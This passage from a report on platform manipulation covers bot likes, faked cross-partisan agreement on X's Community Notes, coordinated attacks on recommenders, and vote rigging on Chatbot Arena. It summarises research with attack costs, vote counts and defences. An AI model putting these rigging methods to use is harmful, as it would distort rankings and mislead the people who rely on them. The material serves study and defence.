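| At most ten likes from each set of linked accounts | 100 | 50 | Splits the bots into 20 sets with no visible links | 240 |
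| Twice the number of likes from the less keen camp | 80 | 10 | Makes half the bots behave like the other camp | 210 |

All four changes put post A ahead at first, but the operator can reverse each result by having the bots imitate something different. Weighting likes by the estimated probability that an account is human gives the operator a reason to make bots copy whatever raises that estimate. It also leaves every bot with some influence. If a like costs a quarter of a cent, roughly what NATO's research centre paid, and is worth one cent to the buyer at full weight, weighting makes the purchase unprofitable only when the bots' estimated probability of being human is below 25%.

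Counting only verified accounts gives operators a reason to rent credentials. In the example, the operator needs only 20 more because the rule also discards 70 of post A's 100 genuine likes.

Caps reward operators who hide the links between their accounts. The influence limiter avoids this by capping each new rater separately, but this also delays honest newcomers. The last design gives operators a reason to make their bots appear to disagree with each other, a problem X has studied in a working system.

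### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes lets X users attach corrections to misleading posts and rate each other's notes. A note needs support from people who usually disagree, so a large one-sided majority is not enough. This approach is called bridging. Meta uses a similar system.

X's algorithm places each rater on a scale according to their past ratings, which in practice usually separates the political left from the right. For each note, it then fits a straight line to the ratings, with the rater's position on the horizontal axis. Suppose raters at −0.5 call a note helpful, which counts as 1, and the same number at +0.5 call it unhelpful, which counts as 0. The fitted line slopes down from 1 to 0, passing through 0.5 at the centre. If both groups call the note helpful, the line is flat at a height of 1. X adjusts the height at the centre for how generous the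 raters usually are and how few ratings there are, and shows the note if the result is above 0.40.

A thousand bots on one side would mostly make the line steeper. Bridging therefore resists crude manipulation without identifying any bots. However, it also rejects much that isn't manipulation. Of 1.85 million notes written by January 2025, 7.9% had helpful status and 88.1% still needed more ratings. A ranking system built this way would also do badly with posts that only one group cares about, such as news of a local football club.

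*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) showed how an operator could fake agreement. Past ratings determine a rater's position, so the operator can set each account's position by choosing how it rates old notes. In a simulation, 100 accounts each rated 100 notes and ended up spread across most of the range of positions. The accounts could then all support the same note, and the algorithm would treat them as people who normally disagree.

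With well-placed accounts, fewer than ten ratings could push up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores past the threshold. The researchers estimated the cost at $30.50 per note: ten phone-verified accounts at $3 a month each, plus five cents of labour per rating. They also found that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's score. If all the note's supporters are on the left, one "not helpful" rating from further left tilts the fitted line upwards towards the centre.

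These figures are for the core algorithm alone. X also looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes, so reusing the ten accounts is risky. New ratings from other users could also overturn the result.

X has since added a check that recalculates each note's score using only ratings it requested from contributors, and holds the note back if the two scores differ too much. An operator can decide how an account votes but not whether X asks that account for a rating. If X asked a random 1% of accounts, the operator would need about 100 times as many accounts, which would cost roughly $3,000 per note. That figure comes from the researchers' cost model, not from a test of the deployed check. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes at xAI.

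Manipulators can also try to block notes. In simulations reported in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), coordinated raters making up 5% to 20% of all raters could suppress all the helpful notes they targeted while leaving most others unaffected. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) points out that nobody has formally stated what bridging guarantees, so researchers have to find its weaknesses by experiment.

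### Coordinated content in a feedback loop

Changing a post's score matters most if it changes what other people see. *CoSimRec* (Li, Shao and Lyu, July 2026) measured this in a simulation. Coordinated accounts interacted with 40 target items out of 1,000, the recommender updated its rankings, and simulated users responded to their ten recommendations. Their responses then fed into the next round, for 30 rounds in total. The researchers compared each run with an otherwise identical one without the attack to measure how much the attack increased the targets' share of other users' recommendations.

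| Recommender | News data | Film data | Music data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points |
| Most popular items | 3 points | 14 points | 47 points |
| Mix of popularity, personal taste and other signals | 8 points | 16 points | 39 points |

The attack had no effect on the random recommender because its output does not depend on behaviour. But when the system ranked by popularity, coordinated accounts captured almost half of all recommendations on the music data.

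A more sophisticated recommender, which learns from the network of users and items, was harder to manipulate. Fake profiles that interacted only with their target had almost no effect. Those that also interacted with popular films, and so shared some of real users' tastes, began to work consistently once there was one for every four ordinary users, and raised the target's share by about 3.5 points.

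Li and colleagues also tested defences. Penalising items that received synchronised activity reduced the targets' exposure in every setting. Making recommendations more varied increased the targets' exposure on average, probably because it also pushed down competing items. The largest reductions, over 98% in several cases, came from a penalty that used information in the simulator about which items were targets. A real platform would have to obtain that information, and unlike the simulation, it would make mistakes in measuring synchronisation.

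The main experiments simulated only 200 users, and the effect on the music data shrank when the researchers added more users without adding more attackers. The simulation shows that coordinated activity can spread through a feedback loop, but it doesn't measure how often this happens on real platforms. Li and colleagues recommend extra checks rather than automatic suppression, because legitimate groups also synchronise their activity.

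### Vote rigging on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks AI models by popular vote. A user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site scores each model so that the difference between two scores predicts how often one model beats the other. Companies advertise their rankings, so they have a reason to cheat.

The models' anonymity is supposed to prevent vote manipulation, but two studies from January 2025 found that it offers little protection. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a simple classifier that counted the words in an answer could usually recognise a chosen model with over 95% accuracy. In a simulation based on real votes, an attacker needed 3,127 votes to move the fifth-ranked model to first place. Casting those votes took about 206,000 prompts because the model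 seldom came up.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, made the attack more efficient by also rigging votes in matches that don't include the attacker's model. If that model is just behind model B, for example, voting for model C against B lowers B's score and may let the attacker's model overtake it. Added to 1.7 million real votes, 20,000 rigged votes of this kind raised a model by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only in matches with their own model. Smaller gains took only hundreds of votes.

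Min and colleagues then discarded votes that contradicted a model's past record. Even with the strictest filter they tested, the gain was still six or seven places. Such a filter also removes honest votes for a weak model that happens to give the better answer.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* tested a defence in which the site publishes slightly wrong scores and keeps the accurate ones private. An attacker can avoid suspicion by voting according to the published ranking whenever their own model is absent, but they then copy its errors, whereas honest voters respond to the answers in front of them. Larger errors make attackers easier to catch but also make the published ranking less accurate.

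When these studies appeared, Chatbot Arena knew of no attempt to rig its ranking and was adding logins and CAPTCHAs. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* now says that a model needs at least 1,000 votes to be listed and that the scores correct for how often each model appears, but neither rule checks who is voting.

An attacker may be able to manipulate a leaderboard with honest votes. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) simulated voters who always chose the better answer but wrote their prompts in a language that suited one model. Adding up to 10,000 such votes on Hungarian prompts to about 100,000 real votes moved one model from 33rd to 18th place. A site can reduce this effect by giving each group of prompts equal weight, however many votes the group receives.

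### The case for leaving authenticity out

The votes on Hungarian prompts could come from real people who each have one account and sincerely prefer the answers they choose. A perfect test of whether each vote was human, unique and sincere would accept them all, and the ranking would still be wrong. This supports a rival view that platforms should target deception, harm or undeclared coordination instead of authenticity.

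Insincere activity can also be useful. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) studies campaigns in which users deliberately interact with content they think an algorithm is suppressing. A recommender with limited data may learn only the majority's tastes and offer popular items to everyone. In the paper's model, members of the majority can correct this by boosting a niche item, as long as they don't boost it so much that the system mistakes their own tastes for the minority's.

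Another test of the idea used data from Goodreads, a site for book reviews. It simulated a campaign in which 80% of the readers who mainly liked popular books added niche ones to their shelves. Recommendations for readers of niche books improved significantly, with very little effect on overall accuracy. In a survey of 100 users of such platforms, 32 said they had tried to influence other people's feeds. A system that counted only sincere interactions would discard this kind of activity, even though it helped the recommender serve more people in the simulation.

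The rival targets may also be easier to observe. A victim can report a scam, an investigator can check whether a shop exists, and a viewer can press "See less often". If a platform ranks posts by whether each viewer values them, it doesn't need to know who else liked a post, except where those likes affect its predictions. It also doesn't have to exclude people without credentials or decide whether a shopping agent is authentic.

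This argument works well for personalised feeds, where the viewer can judge the result, but less well for polls, public like counts and payments. If one person casts two hundred extra votes in a poll, each vote may be harmless and deceive no one in particular, but the total is still wrong. An advertiser who pays for human attention also needs to know whether humans saw the advert.

The rival targets also suffer from missing information. Many victims never report a scam, so a platform that counts reports faces the same uncertainty as one that counts the bots it has caught. A target based on deception about who runs an account restates one of the five meanings of authenticity, and one based on undeclared coordination combines two of them, independence and honesty about control. To enforce a rule against either practice, the platform still has to find out who is giving the instructions.

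### What each meaning requires

A platform therefore has to decide which property its score should measure before it looks for an anchor. A credential can help with duplicate accounts, for example, but not with paid opinions. The table lists the extra information needed for each meaning of authenticity and who might provide it.

| Meaning of authenticity | Extra information the target needs | Who could supply it |
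|---|---|---|
| A human is acting | Evidence that a person carried out this action, or that software did | Device makers, providers of liveness checks, and AI companies whose agents sign their requests |
| One person, one account | Proof that the holder has no other account on the platform | Governments and other credential issuers, with random audits to measure how many credentials people rent out |
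| Honest about control | The identity of whoever directs and pays for the account | Advertisers' verified records, payment companies, AI companies that see an operator's requests, and courts or regulators that can demand documents |
| Real opinion or interest | What the person thinks when no payment or instruction depends on the answer | The person, in a confidential survey, and payment records from companies that sell engagement |
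| Independent of others | Whether several accounts followed the same instructions | Campaign organisers who declare their role, participants who disclose their instructions, and investigators with access to sellers' orders |
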